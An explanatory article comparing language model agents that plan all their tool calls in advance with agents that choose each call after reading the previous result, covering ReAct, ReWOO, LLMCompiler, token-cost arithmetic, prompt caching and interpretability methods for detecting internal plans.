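# Planning tool calls in advance or one at a time: language model agents and their internal plans

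## How a tool-using language model agent runs

A large language model takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. On its own, it cannot query a database or send an email, and its information ends with its training data. A language model agent combines such a model with software that carries out the actions the model requests, gives it the results, and runs it again until the task is done. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, treat ReAct, a prompting method that Yao and colleagues published in 2023, as the starting point for the usual pattern, in which the model repeatedly reasons in text, acts, and reads the result.

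Some agents write out every action before taking the first, while others choose each action after seeing the result of the previous one. The choice affects cost and sometimes accuracy. It also bears on the harder question of whether a model, while writing one action, already holds information internally about later ones. The effects of the choice and the answer to that question both depend on what the software gives the model at each step and what the model computes from it.

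### One cycle of the loop

Take the question "Which company has more employees, Google or the parent company of Instagram?" In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) break it into four steps over a knowledge base, a database of things and the links between them. The steps are to find Google, find Instagram, follow the link from Instagram to its parent company, and compare the two companies' employee numbers. The agent can find Google at any point before the comparison. The order of the Instagram steps matters, because the agent needs the parent company's name to look up its size and may have to get that name from an earlier lookup.

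The name "Meta" appears in plenty of training data, so a model can write it into a request without looking anything up. A request that mentions Meta therefore doesn't prove that the agent got the name from a lookup. Otani and colleagues similarly caution that current models can answer many of the questions in HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions over Wikipedia, without any tools.

The agent's first cycle begins with its context, which is all the text the model can see: general instructions, a description of each tool, and the question. The model often starts by writing some reasoning, such as that it needs to find Instagram's owner. It then writes a tool call, which is a structured text request that names a tool and gives its arguments. According to *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own"; outside software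 has to extract the request from the output and execute it.

OpenAI documents how this works for its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. The model writes a header that names the tool, then the arguments in JSON (a plain-text format for labelled values), then a special marker that closes the call. When the marker appears, the surrounding software stops generating text and runs the tool. It adds the text the tool returns, called the observation, to the context as a new message just after the call. The software then runs the model again on the whole context, including the model's earlier reasoning. In the Instagram case, the observation might be the single word "Meta", and the model can now write the comparison.

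The loop ends when the model writes an answer without calling another tool. According to Anthropic, a single response can contain several calls, and the software returns their results together. So even an agent that works step by step sometimes chooses more than one action before it sees a result.

Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, put the cycle into symbols. Let $c$ stand for the fixed part of the context, meaning the instructions and the task. Let $h_t$ stand for the record of the first $t$ cycles, with the reasoning text $r$, the tool call $a$ and the observation $o$ from each:

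$$h_t = (r_1, a_1, o_1, \ldots, r_t, a_t, o_t)$$

The model draws its next reasoning text and its next call from a probability distribution that depends on both:

$$r_{t+1}, a_{t+1} \sim P_{LM}(\,\cdot \mid c, h_t)$$

Executing $a_{t+1}$ yields $o_{t+1}$, and the record grows by one cycle. Everything to the right of the bar is text. The formula does not include a private memory that the model updates as it goes, which affects whether a plan can last from one call to the next.

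An agent's prompt grows quickly. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can make hundreds of tool calls in response to one user message. Each new prompt normally contains the whole previous prompt, unchanged, followed by the latest material. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in and produce in one run, so when a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute.

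### Inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *PatchLens* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Each token occupies one position in the sequence. The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then updates in turn. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a vector of 4,096 numbers at each position.

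A layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time. Neither part overwrites the vector; each adds its result to what is already there. The vector that runs up through the layers in this way, one at every token position, is the residual stream. Following *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), and leaving out some rescaling, one layer's update at position $i$ looks like this:

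$$x_i' = x_i + \mathrm{Attention}(x_1, \ldots, x_i)$$
$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i' + \mathrm{MLP}(x_i')$$

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software uses those scores to pick the next token, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process. A thirty-token tool call takes thirty repetitions.

For attention, the model computes three more vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, the model compares the query at $i$ with the keys at other positions, turns the comparisons into weights, and adds up the values in proportion to the weights. A mask restricts this to position $i$ and the positions before it; *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) includes this mask in its review of the architecture. So information flows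 only forward through the text, and only the last position has access to all of it.

Suppose the model writes its call about Instagram before the observation "Meta" arrives. The vectors at the positions of the call therefore cannot contain anything from that observation. If they carry information about the parent company, or about the comparison two calls later, it must come from the earlier text or from what the model learned in training. This makes those positions a fair place to look for signs of a plan.

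The mask also reduces the computation an agent needs. Adding text to the end of a context doesn't change the earlier keys and values, so the software can store them in a key-value cache and reuse them for new positions. *Inside the Codex Agent Loop* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes how Codex uses this cache, and Bolin confirms the general point that Codex reuses computation from earlier runs whenever the new prompt begins with exactly the old one. He writes that this reuse makes the computation for generating text grow linearly over a conversation instead of quadratically. Changing the list of tools partway through breaks the match, because the tool descriptions are near the beginning of the prompt. Losing the cached copies only adds time and expense, because running the same model on the same text again produces the same keys and values, apart from rounding.

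### Reading activations and changing them

An activation is the vector at a given layer and token position. *PatchLens* divides the methods for studying activations into observational and interventional ones. Observational methods, such as probes, show what activations represent without changing the model's computation. Interventional methods, such as activation patching, change an activation and measure the effect on the output.

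A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some fact from activations. The researcher collects many activations, labels each one according to whether the fact holds, fits the classifier on part of the collection and tests it on the rest. In its common linear form, which *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) sets out, the probe multiplies the activation $x$ by a learned list of weights $W$ and squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1:

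$$P(y = 1 \mid x) = \sigma(xW)$$

The classifier is deliberately simple because a large one might compute the fact from other information in the activation. A linear classifier can do little more than detect what the activation already contains in a readable form.

In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) ran the open model Qwen3-32B as a customer-service agent in a simulated shop. They took pairs of tool calls from the same run and used a probe to predict whether the earlier call's output had supplied an argument of the later one. Of 1,129 pairs, 843 had no such link, so a probe that always predicted "no" would be right about 75% of the time while detecting nothing. Researchers therefore often report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a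 randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect probe gets 1, while chance performance, including always predicting "no", gets 0.5. Sun and Kazakov's probe got 0.869.

A score like that could still reflect the flexibility of the probe or a flaw in the test. The random-label control checks for this by shuffling the labels, so that they no longer have anything to do with the activations, and repeating the whole procedure. Sun and Kazakov did so 500 times and got a mean AUROC of 0.491 and a maximum of 0.565, so the probe's flexibility does not explain the real score. But a classifier that saw only the positions of the two calls in the run and the number of calls, with no activations, reached 0.792. Much of what the probe picked up was therefore predictable from the order of the calls, and a probe result is hard to interpret without comparing it to a classifier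 of this kind.

Even a probe that beats every such baseline shows only a correlation. A researcher can extract the information from the activation, but the model might not use it. A residual stream contains a lot of information about the text so far, and some of it has no effect on what the model writes next.

Activation patching directly tests whether an activation affects the output. It takes three runs (forward passes), with the patch made in the third (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). For example, a researcher runs the model on the question about Instagram, then on the same question about LinkedIn, whose parent company is Microsoft, and saves the activations from both runs. In the third run, the model gets the Instagram question again, but the researcher replaces its activation at one chosen layer and position with the one from the LinkedIn run and lets the remaining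 layers compute as usual. If the model now writes "Microsoft" instead of "Meta", the replaced activation helped determine the name. The change in output is evidence of cause because the first and third runs used the same text and differed only in the activation. Repeating the swap across layers and positions shows where the relevant information is located.

Sun and Kazakov patched activations at an earlier call and found a small shift in what their probe read at a later one, so the information does travel through the model. But the agent's next tool call did not change in any of their cases. This negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one would have been, since a model can hold the same information in several places and a patch may reach only one of them. Still, the experiment does not show that the agent used what the probe could read to choose its calls.

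### Three meanings of "plan"

Writers on agents use "plan" for different things, which need different kinds of evidence. A *written plan* is text or code in the model's context that sets out what to do, whoever wrote it. Codex has a built-in tool for writing such plans, named "update_plan", and the gpt-oss models sometimes list their intended steps for the user before a series of calls. Otani and colleagues use "plan" more strictly, for a sequence of tool calls. A person can read a written plan, and the model can read it in every later cycle while it stays in the context, but nothing in the ordinary loop forces the agent to follow it.

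The *realised sequence* consists of the tool calls that the software executed, in order, with their observations. A sensible sequence does not show that the model planned it in advance. For example, an agent might find Instagram, move on to Meta and then compare Meta with Google. The question dictates most of that order, so a model that chose each call only when it came to it could produce the same record.

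An *internal plan* is information in the model's activations about its later actions that helps cause those actions. For example, the model would have an internal plan if, while it wrote the first lookup, its residual stream contained information about the later comparison, and changing that information would change the comparison. This would be true even if the text contained no plan. A probe can provide evidence that the information is present, but showing that it helps cause the later action requires an intervention.

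## Single-shot planning and interleaved execution defined

Otani and colleagues distinguish the two designs by the text the model has when it chooses a tool call. Let $q$ be the user's question, and let $a_t$ and $o_t$ again be the tool call and the observation at step $t$. The policy $\pi$ is the model together with its instructions.

In interleaved execution, the model chooses each call after reading the observations from all the earlier ones:

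$$a_t \sim \pi(q, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

This is the loop formula of Gupta and colleagues without the reasoning text. In single-shot planning, the model writes the complete set of $T$ calls from the question alone:

$$(a_1, \ldots, a_T) \sim \pi(q)$$

The software then executes the calls without running the model in between. The agent may still stop partway and write a new plan for the remaining steps, which is called replanning. If it does so after step $k$, the model draws the new plan $\mathcal{P}'$ from the history up to that point:

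$$\mathcal{P}' \sim \pi(q, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_k, o_k)$$

An interleaved agent would choose its next call from the same history. Otani and colleagues conclude that the designs differ only in when the model uses the observations.

A model writes even a single-shot plan one token at a time, so the second call in the plan can depend on the first. Splitting the probability of the whole plan into one factor per call makes the comparison exact:

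$$\pi(a_1, \ldots, a_T \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

Each factor is the interleaved formula without the observations. An agent that asked its model for one call at a time but hid the results from it would therefore be doing single-shot planning, except for the wording of the prompts.

While software executes a single-shot plan, it stores the plan and the model doesn't run, so the model doesn't need to retain information between calls. An interleaved agent has to run the model again to produce each call. If its reasoning text doesn't mention a later call, any plan for that call could only be in the model's activations.

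### Planning horizon and monitoring

Single-shot planning and interleaved execution differ in planning horizon and monitoring, which are easy to confuse. The planning horizon is the number of tool calls the agent fixes before it executes the next one. Monitoring is the rule for when the model sees observations and can change course. Interleaved execution has a horizon of one call and *eager* monitoring, which happens after every call. Single-shot planning has a horizon that covers the whole task, and its monitoring can be *lazy*, with results shown to the model only when something triggers a check, or absent.

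An agent could also combine a long horizon with eager monitoring. For the question about Google and Instagram's parent company, it could plan all four calls, execute one, read the result, and rewrite the other three. Or it could fix two calls at a time and look at the results after each pair.

According to Otani and colleagues, many studies tested full plans without any replanning and then described planning ahead as brittle. Such a test changes both the planning horizon and the monitoring, so it cannot show which one caused the failures. Their own full-plan agent replans whenever a call fails, which for a knowledge base means returning no valid result.

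That trigger misses calls that succeed but return the wrong result. If the lookup for "Google" returned the entry for the search engine instead of the company, the call would count as a success and the plan would continue, at least until a later call tried to get the number of employees from that entry. An interleaved agent would read the wrong entry immediately and could correct the mistake, though it might not.

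### ReAct

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) is the standard example of interleaved execution. It adds language to the set of actions an agent can take, so at each step the model can either act or write a "thought". A thought adds text to the context that the model can use in later steps, but it changes nothing outside the model and so produces no observation. For HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues put six hand-written records of thoughts, actions and observations into the prompt of PaLM-540B, a Google model, and it continued in the same format without being trained to do so.

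On the Google and Instagram question, a ReAct agent with knowledge-base tools might first run the model to produce the thought that it needs the sizes of two companies and a call to find Google. In the next three runs, the model requests Instagram, then Instagram's parent company, then the comparison. In the fifth run, after four tool calls, it reads the result and answers.

If the request for the parent company had returned nothing, the model could have reworded it in its next call. Yao and colleagues list reformulating a search as one use of thoughts, along with breaking down the question, extracting facts from observations, and tracking progress.

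These agents are interleaved because they all read each observation before choosing the next call. The thoughts are useful, but interleaving doesn't require them. Yao and colleagues also tested a version without thoughts, and for tasks with many actions they let the model decide when to write one.

### ReWOO

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, proposed a single-shot design with three parts: a planner, workers and a solver. The name stands for "reasoning without observation". The planner is a language model that writes a short description and a tool call for every step, and gives each future result a label. Its plan for the running example could look like this, with simplified tool names:

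```
Plan: Find Google in the knowledge base.       #E1 = Find[Google]
Plan: Find Instagram in the knowledge base.    #E2 = Find[Instagram]
Plan: Get Instagram's parent company.          #E3 = ParentCompany[#E2]
Plan: Compare the numbers of employees.        #E4 = CompareEmployees[#E1, #E3]
```

The label #E3 is a placeholder for a result that does not exist yet. The workers execute the calls, and the software replaces each label with its result wherever a later call needs it. When the parent-company lookup returns "Meta", the comparison receives "Meta" as an argument. The solver, another run of a language model, then gets the question, the descriptions and all the evidence, and writes the answer. The model runs twice regardless of how many steps the plan has, unless some of the tools are language models themselves.

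The planner's input never includes the word "Meta". Placeholders let an observation determine the argument of a later call without passing through the model. A single-shot plan therefore fixes which tools run and where their results go, but can leave some argument values open.

But literal substitution can go wrong. If #E3 contained a paragraph about Instagram's history instead of a company name, the comparison tool would receive the paragraph. A plan can use a separate language model as a tool to extract a name from a passage, and Xu and colleagues provided one alongside Wikipedia search in their HotpotQA tests. ReWOO also doesn't return observations to the planner, so it cannot replace a plan that turns out to be wrong. The solver can only partly compensate for a bad plan, though Xu and colleagues found that instructing it to use the plans and evidence "with caution" improved the results.

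### Parallel scheduling and replanning

The labels in a ReWOO plan show which calls have to wait for others. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*, used this information to run calls at the same time. Their system, LLMCompiler, also begins with a planner that writes out calls with placeholders, such as \$1 and \$2. The task fetching unit, which is ordinary software, fills in each call's placeholders and sends it to an executor as soon as its inputs are ready. The executor runs all the calls it has received in parallel.

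In the running example, the lookups of Google and Instagram start together. The request for the parent company starts when the Instagram lookup finishes, even if the Google lookup is still running, and the comparison starts once the results for both companies are in. If every call took one second, the calls would take three seconds in total instead of four. Kim and colleagues report that LLMCompiler was up to 3.7 times as fast as ReAct, which also runs the model again after every call.

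They save more time by starting calls while the planner is still writing. Single-shot planning is usually described as writing the whole plan before executing any of it, so these systems don't quite fit the description. But the planner doesn't read the early results while it writes the later calls, so the calls still depend only on the question and the formula $(a_1, \ldots, a_T) \sim \pi(q)$ still holds. An agent's classification therefore depends more on what the model has read when it writes each call than on when the calls run.

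LLMCompiler can also replan. The executor returns its results to the planner, which writes a new set of calls, and the cycle repeats until the agent has an answer. Kim and colleagues used this for the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The useful later moves depend on which earlier combinations worked, so the planner cannot choose them at the start.

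A related design, plan-and-execute, plans at a higher level. As Gupta and colleagues describe it, a planning step breaks the task into a sequence of subtasks, and a ReAct-style agent carries out each one. The agent may also receive the overall plan and summaries of the earlier subtasks. For the running example, the subtasks might be "find out how large Google is", "find out how large Instagram's parent company is" and "compare them". The agent would decide only during the second subtask that it needs two lookups. A version with replanning revises the remaining subtasks once it has the results of the finished ones.

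Plan-and-execute is therefore single-shot at the level of subtasks and interleaved at the level of tool calls. Otani and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of tool calls, so by their definition it is interleaved. Many descriptions of agents that "plan first" leave it unclear whether the plan consists of subtasks or tool calls, which is worth checking before comparing their results. One reason to use subtasks is that the agent can leave the full record of each one out of later prompts. Gupta and colleagues also warn that the initial plan may be inaccurate.

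### Programs that call tools

A plan can also take the form of a computer program. Hu and colleagues treat program-aided methods as a separate group from interleaved designs and designs that separate planning from execution. By the definitions above, a program that the model writes before any tool runs is a single-shot plan in a more expressive notation.

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives the example of finding which team members have exceeded their travel budget. With ordinary tool calls, the model fetches a list of 20 people and then each person's expenses, which puts more than 2,000 expense items in its context. With programmatic tool calling, the model writes one Python script, which runs in an isolated environment. Whenever the script calls a tool, it pauses until the developer's software supplies the result. The script adds up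 the expenses and compares them with the limits. The model receives only what the script prints at the end, in this case the two or three people who overspent.

Anthropic reported in that post that average use on complex research tasks fell 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297 tokens. Its newer documentation, *Programmatic tool calling*, reports a similar drop of about 38% in billed input tokens on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, with no change in accuracy. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, scores also stayed the same, but cost rose by about 8%. The agent made only one or two sequential calls per turn in those tasks, so a script could save few model runs and added overhead of its own. Outsiders cannot check these internal evaluations, although a company has little reason to invent an unfavourable result.

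OpenAI offers the same feature with JavaScript. Its *Programmatic Tool Calling* recommends programs for stages with predictable control flow. It recommends direct calls where each result should influence the model's next decision, and for actions that change data or need a person's approval.

In both companies' current documentation, direct calling is the default. Unless a developer changes a setting for a given tool, the model can only request that tool directly, and the result goes into its context. The standard agent loop is therefore still interleaved in 2026, though one response can contain several calls. The documentation doesn't show how many developers keep this default, but research agents follow a similar pattern. Jia, Kawaharazuka and Okada write in *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling* (2026) that most agents use loops like ReAct's, and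 that many supposedly new designs differ from ReAct mainly in their prompts. Otani and colleagues could not use the built-in tool-calling interfaces for their full-plan agent, so they had the model write its plans as plain JSON.

### The cost in input tokens

Providers charge for the text a model reads as well as the text it writes, and an interleaved agent reads the same text many times. Xu and colleagues calculated the difference between this and single-shot planning. Let $C$, $S$ and $Q$ be the numbers of tokens in the instructions, the worked examples and the question, and let $m_j$ be the number of tokens that step $j$ adds through its thought, call and observation.

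The first run of the model reads $C + S + Q$ tokens. The second reads those again plus $m_1$, the third reads all of that plus $m_2$, and so on. Over $k$ runs, the model reads the fixed part $k$ times and the text from step $j$ another $k - j$ times:

$$N_{\text{interleaved}} = k(C + S + Q) + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} (k - j)\, m_j$$

When every step adds the same number of tokens $m$, the sum equals $m\,k(k-1)/2$, which grows with the square of the number of steps. In ReWOO, the planner reads the instructions, examples and question once. The solver reads its own instructions, the question, and the description and evidence from each step. If $p_j$ is the number of tokens in the description and evidence for step $j$, and both sets of instructions are equally long, the total is:

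$$N_{\text{ReWOO}} = 2C + S + 2Q + \sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j$$

ReWOO's input grows only in proportion to the number of steps. If the instructions are 1,000 tokens, the examples 2,000, the question 50, and each of five steps 300, the interleaved agent reads the fixed 3,050 tokens five times, or 15,250 in all. It also rereads earlier steps, which adds $300 \times (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 3{,}000$ tokens and brings the total to 18,250. ReWOO reads $2{,}000 + 2{,}000 + 100 + 1{,}500 = 5{,}600$ tokens, less than a third as many.

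The same prompt lengths with other numbers of steps give:

| Steps | Interleaved | ReWOO |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3,050 | 4,400 |
| 2 | 6,400 | 4,700 |
| 5 | 18,250 | 5,600 |
| 10 | 44,000 | 7,100 |
| 20 | 118,000 | 10,100 |

For a single step, planning ahead uses more tokens, because the solver is an extra run. The interleaved equation also slightly understates the tokens read, because it counts the run that gives the final answer as one of the $k$ steps. Five steps therefore include only four tool calls whose results the model reads. An agent that made five calls and then answered would run six times and read 22,800 tokens.

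Xu and colleagues' measurements fit this pattern. On HotpotQA, with six examples in the prompt and between four and five steps per question, ReAct used about 9,795 tokens per question and ReWOO about 1,986. On StrategyQA, whose questions call for implicit reasoning steps, the prompt contained one example and the agents took about three steps. ReAct used 1,686 tokens per question there and ReWOO 1,287. Most of the saving on HotpotQA therefore depends on a long prompt that the interleaved agent has to keep rereading.

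Prompt caching makes that repetition much cheaper, because providers charge less for text whose stored keys and values they can reuse. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes. Reading it back costs 0.1 times the normal price on most models, 0.05 times on Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.025 times on Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI caches by default on models that support it and discounts the reused tokens by up to 95%.

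At Anthropic's standard rates, the threefold difference between the interleaved agent and ReWOO in the five-step example shrinks to about 20%. Of the interleaved agent's 18,250 tokens, 4,250 are new and 14,000 are repeats. The new tokens cost as much as 5,312 ordinary ones and the repeats as much as 1,400, for a total of about 6,700. ReWOO's total stays at 5,600 because its planner and solver have different prompts and so have nothing to reuse within one task. At the rate for Fable 5.1, the interleaved total falls to about 5,660, and the difference almost disappears.

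That comparison assumes an empty cache at the start. A busy service would usually have the instructions and examples cached already, which helps ReWOO too. If the provider will cache prompts this short, the totals at the standard rates are equivalent to about 3,260 tokens for the interleaved agent and 2,000 for ReWOO. Much of the gap also remains on long tasks. With twenty steps and an empty cache, the totals are equivalent to about 21,900 tokens for the interleaved agent and 10,100 for ReWOO, because caching discounts the term that grows with the square of the number of steps but doesn't remove it.

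Caching does not reduce the number of times the model runs, so an interleaved agent is still slower even when it costs about the same. Both equations also leave out the cost of the text the model writes. Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input on Claude Sonnet 5, so if an agent reasons at length before every call, that reasoning may cost more than rereading the prompt.

### Hard cases

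A program with branches doesn't quite fit the formula for single-shot planning, because there is no fixed sequence $a_1, \ldots, a_T$. One of Anthropic's sample scripts checks the size of a file, then reads the whole file if it is small and a summary if it is large. Another tests three servers in turn and stops at the first healthy one, so it may make one, two or three calls. What the model writes in advance is a rule $f$ that chooses each call from the results so far:

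$$f \sim \pi(q), \qquad a_t = f(a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

In a branching program, the next call depends on the same history as in interleaved execution, but a rule fixed in advance chooses it without running the model again. A branching program is therefore single-shot. A ReWOO plan is the simplest case, in which the rule only fills in placeholders. However, the model has to foresee each condition and express it in code. A check for whether a file is larger than 10,000 bytes is easy to write, but a check for whether a passage looks reliable is hard to write unless the script can call another language model.

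Many agents keep a to-do list and revise it as they work. The model may follow this written plan closely, but the software does not execute it. The model still writes every tool call after reading the latest observation, so the agent is interleaved. One simple test is whether the plan would still run if the model stopped after writing it. A ReWOO plan would run to the end, but a to-do list would not run at all. ReAct already covers this case, since Yao and colleagues describe thoughts as a way to create, track and adjust plans.

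An agent that makes several calls in one response falls between the two designs. The model might request the lookups of Google and Instagram together, read both results, and then request the parent company. Its planning horizon is two for the first response and one for the next, and it receives results only after each batch. Otani and colleagues count agents that batch independent calls as variants of step-by-step planning, which seems right for a task with several rounds. But if the question only needs two independent lookups, the first response contains every call, and the run meets the definition of single-shot planning. Because the same agent can fall under different designs on different tasks, the definitions apply most cleanly to individual runs.

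The hardest case to judge is a model that reasons at length before its first call. It might work through the whole question, name all four calls in order, guess that the parent company is Meta, and then request only the lookup of Google. This is still interleaved execution, because the model reads the observation before it writes the second call. The model might then copy out the remaining calls exactly as it had listed them, producing the same sequence as a single-shot plan. The definitions depend only on what the model can read before each call, so an experiment is needed to determine whether the observations change anything.

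Researchers in classical AI, who built planners from logic and search, had names for plans made under uncertainty long before language models. A *conformant* plan is a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal in every situation the planner considers possible, without any observations along the way. For example, a command that creates a folder if it doesn't already exist works whether or not the folder is there. A *contingent* plan has branches that specify in advance what to do after each possible observation.

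ReWOO's plans resemble conformant plans in having no branches, but they use placeholders to pass observations to later calls, and the planner does not check that its plan will succeed in every possible situation. A branching script is closer to a contingent plan, although it usually covers only the outcomes the model anticipated. Kim and colleagues, discussing LLMCompiler, say that an agent can prepare simple if-else branches in advance, but that for more complex branching it may do better to replan once the results are in. An interleaved agent writes no branches and decides what to do about an observation only after it arrives.

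## When planning in advance works as well as step-by-step execution

An interleaved agent is slower than one that plans ahead and usually costs more. The usual reason to use one anyway is accuracy. The standard advice, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is to interleave for exploratory tasks and unfamiliar environments and to plan ahead for well-defined tasks with a known set of tools. Otani and colleagues write that researchers often go further and assume that an agent has to read every result to cope with unreliable tools and data it can't see in advance.

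### The argument for waiting

The reasoning behind that presumption has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The right tool call at a later step depends on what earlier calls return.
2. The model cannot predict what those calls will return.
3. Therefore, the model has to read the earlier results before it writes the later call.

In many tasks, later tool calls depend only partly on the results of earlier ones. For example, answering the question about Google and Instagram's parent company takes the same four calls whatever the lookups return, and only the company name in the comparison varies.

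The conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises, even when both are true. The premises establish that the later call has to depend on the earlier result, but a placeholder or a branch in a program can create that dependence without the model reading the result. The argument also needs the premise that the model cannot write down in advance how the later call should depend on the earlier result. That premise is true for some tasks but not others.

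### A record in one of four tables

Suppose an agent has to fetch a customer's record from a database with four tables. The record is equally likely to be in any of them, and the agent can't tell which without looking. Both premises hold completely in this case.

A plan with one fixed lookup finds the record a quarter of the time. A plan with four fixed lookups always finds it, but always makes four lookups. An agent that works step by step can stop as soon as it finds the record, which takes one, two, three or four lookups with equal probability. On average it needs:

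$$\frac{1 + 2 + 3 + 4}{4} = 2.5$$

So far, reading the results saves one and a half lookups per task. But the model could also write this program before any lookup runs:

```
for table in ["customers", "orders", "invoices", "archive"]:
    record = lookup(table, customer_id)
    if record:
        break
```

The program makes the same lookups as the step-by-step agent and stops at the same point, so it also needs 2.5 lookups on average. It runs the model less often, because the step-by-step agent runs its model before every lookup and once more to answer, while the other agents run theirs once to plan and once to answer.

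| Strategy | Finds the record | Average lookups | Average model runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One fixed lookup | 25% | 1 | 2 |
| Four fixed lookups | 100% | 4 | 2 |
| Step by step | 100% | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Prewritten loop | 100% | 2.5 | 2 |

In this example, the number of lookups depends on whether the plan can branch, not on when the model writes it. With $n$ tables, a plan without branches needs $n$ lookups to be sure of success, while a loop or a step-by-step agent needs $(n+1)/2$ on average. The plan without branches can still be the best choice if lookups use few resources, because software can run them all at once and finish in the time that one takes.

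Xu and colleagues describe a larger version of this problem as a limitation of ReWOO, whose plans have no branches. In their example from ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in simulated rooms, the agent has to put a vase in a safe. The room contains 12 shelves, five drawers, four cabinets and several other pieces of furniture. The planner doesn't know where the vase is, so it has to list every place it could be. Its plan is therefore always as long as the longest possible step-by-step search. A loop over the furniture would remove most of that disadvantage.

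### Actions that the model cannot name in advance

The loop works because the names of all four tables are known in advance. Suppose instead that the agent has to find how many people Google employs in a database whose schema (the names and layout of its tables and columns) it has never seen. The column might be called "employees", "employee_counts", "headcount" or something less obvious. The model can write branches for a few guesses, but it can't cover every possible name.

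A program can fetch the column names, but an if-statement can't decide which of fifty names means "number of employees", because that requires understanding the names. The agent's own model could read them and choose in its next cycle, or the program could call a second language model to do it.

Even here, the agent doesn't need to read the result of every call. It could fetch the schema, read it, and then plan all the remaining calls at once. The example therefore supports reading results once, after the schema call, which is much less than the argument for interleaving requires. Otani and colleagues accept that close step-by-step feedback can be essential when an agent has to discover a schema by exploring, or when the environment is highly uncertain.

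### A controlled comparison from 2026

Otani and colleagues tested how much the choice between planning in advance and step-by-step execution matters for question answering. They used four models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B and Gemini-3-Flash) and five sets of questions. Four of the sets, KQA Pro, GrailQA, WebQSP and GraphQ, require lookups in a knowledge base. The fifth combines up to five HotpotQA questions into each task, and the agent answers them by searching Wikipedia.

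Each agent attempted each of about 3,000 tasks three times. Both designs had the same tools, nearly the same prompts, the same ten worked examples for each task and a limit of 30 tool calls. The full-plan agent could replan up to eight times, but only after a call failed.

The table gives the accuracy of the step-by-step agent minus that of the full-plan agent, in percentage points:

| Questions | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B | Gemini-3-Flash |
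|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| KQA Pro | +0.2 | +1.1 | +1.4 | −3.8 |
| GrailQA | +0.1 | −2.3 | +1.7 | −15.4 |
| WebQSP | −2.2 | −1.2 | +0.4 | −1.6 |
| GraphQ | +0.5 | −0.2 | −2.6 | −17.2 |
| Combined HotpotQA | +3.2 | −1.2 | +9.8 | −2.6 |

In 15 of the 20 comparisons, full plans and step-by-step execution score within three points of each other. The large differences go in both directions. Gemini-3-Flash got 84.5% of GrailQA questions right with full plans and 69.1% step by step. Qwen3-235B got 51.7% of HotpotQA tasks right with full plans and 61.5% step by step. HotpotQA is the only set that uses free text, where the best wording for a search might depend on the previous search's results. That could explain why Qwen did better step by step, but GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash did slightly worse that way on the same tasks.

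Otani and colleagues call this overall result "accuracy parity", which is fair in the sense that neither design was consistently more accurate. The choice can still matter for a particular model. Their statistical analysis covers twelve combinations of a model and a group of questions, and adjusts for the length and branching of the required sequence of calls. In six of the twelve, the designs differed by more than chance would easily explain, with three differences in favour of each. Longer and more branched tasks were harder for both designs, and interleaving gave no consistent advantage on them.

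Planning in advance saves input tokens more consistently. Step-by-step agents used more input tokens in all 20 comparisons, between 1.3 and 4.7 times as many, with a median of about 2.5. The ratio was highest on KQA Pro, where the prompt describes 27 tools and a step-by-step agent rereads the descriptions before every call. It was lower on HotpotQA, which has two tools. These are raw token counts, so prompt caching would shrink the difference in price.

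GPT-5-mini wrote 1.4 to 2.2 times as many output tokens when it worked step by step as when it made a full plan, probably because it reasoned again before each call. The other three models wrote fewer output tokens step by step on every set of questions. Otani and colleagues say that full plans also saved output tokens for Gemini-3-Flash, but their own figures show that it used more with full plans.

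### How far the comparison reaches

In these experiments, the tools handled much of the uncertainty that is supposed to favour interleaving. If a model queried the knowledge base for "employees" when the correct name was "employee_counts", the tool searched for similar names and used GPT-4.1-mini to choose a suitable one, a judgement that an if-statement can't make.

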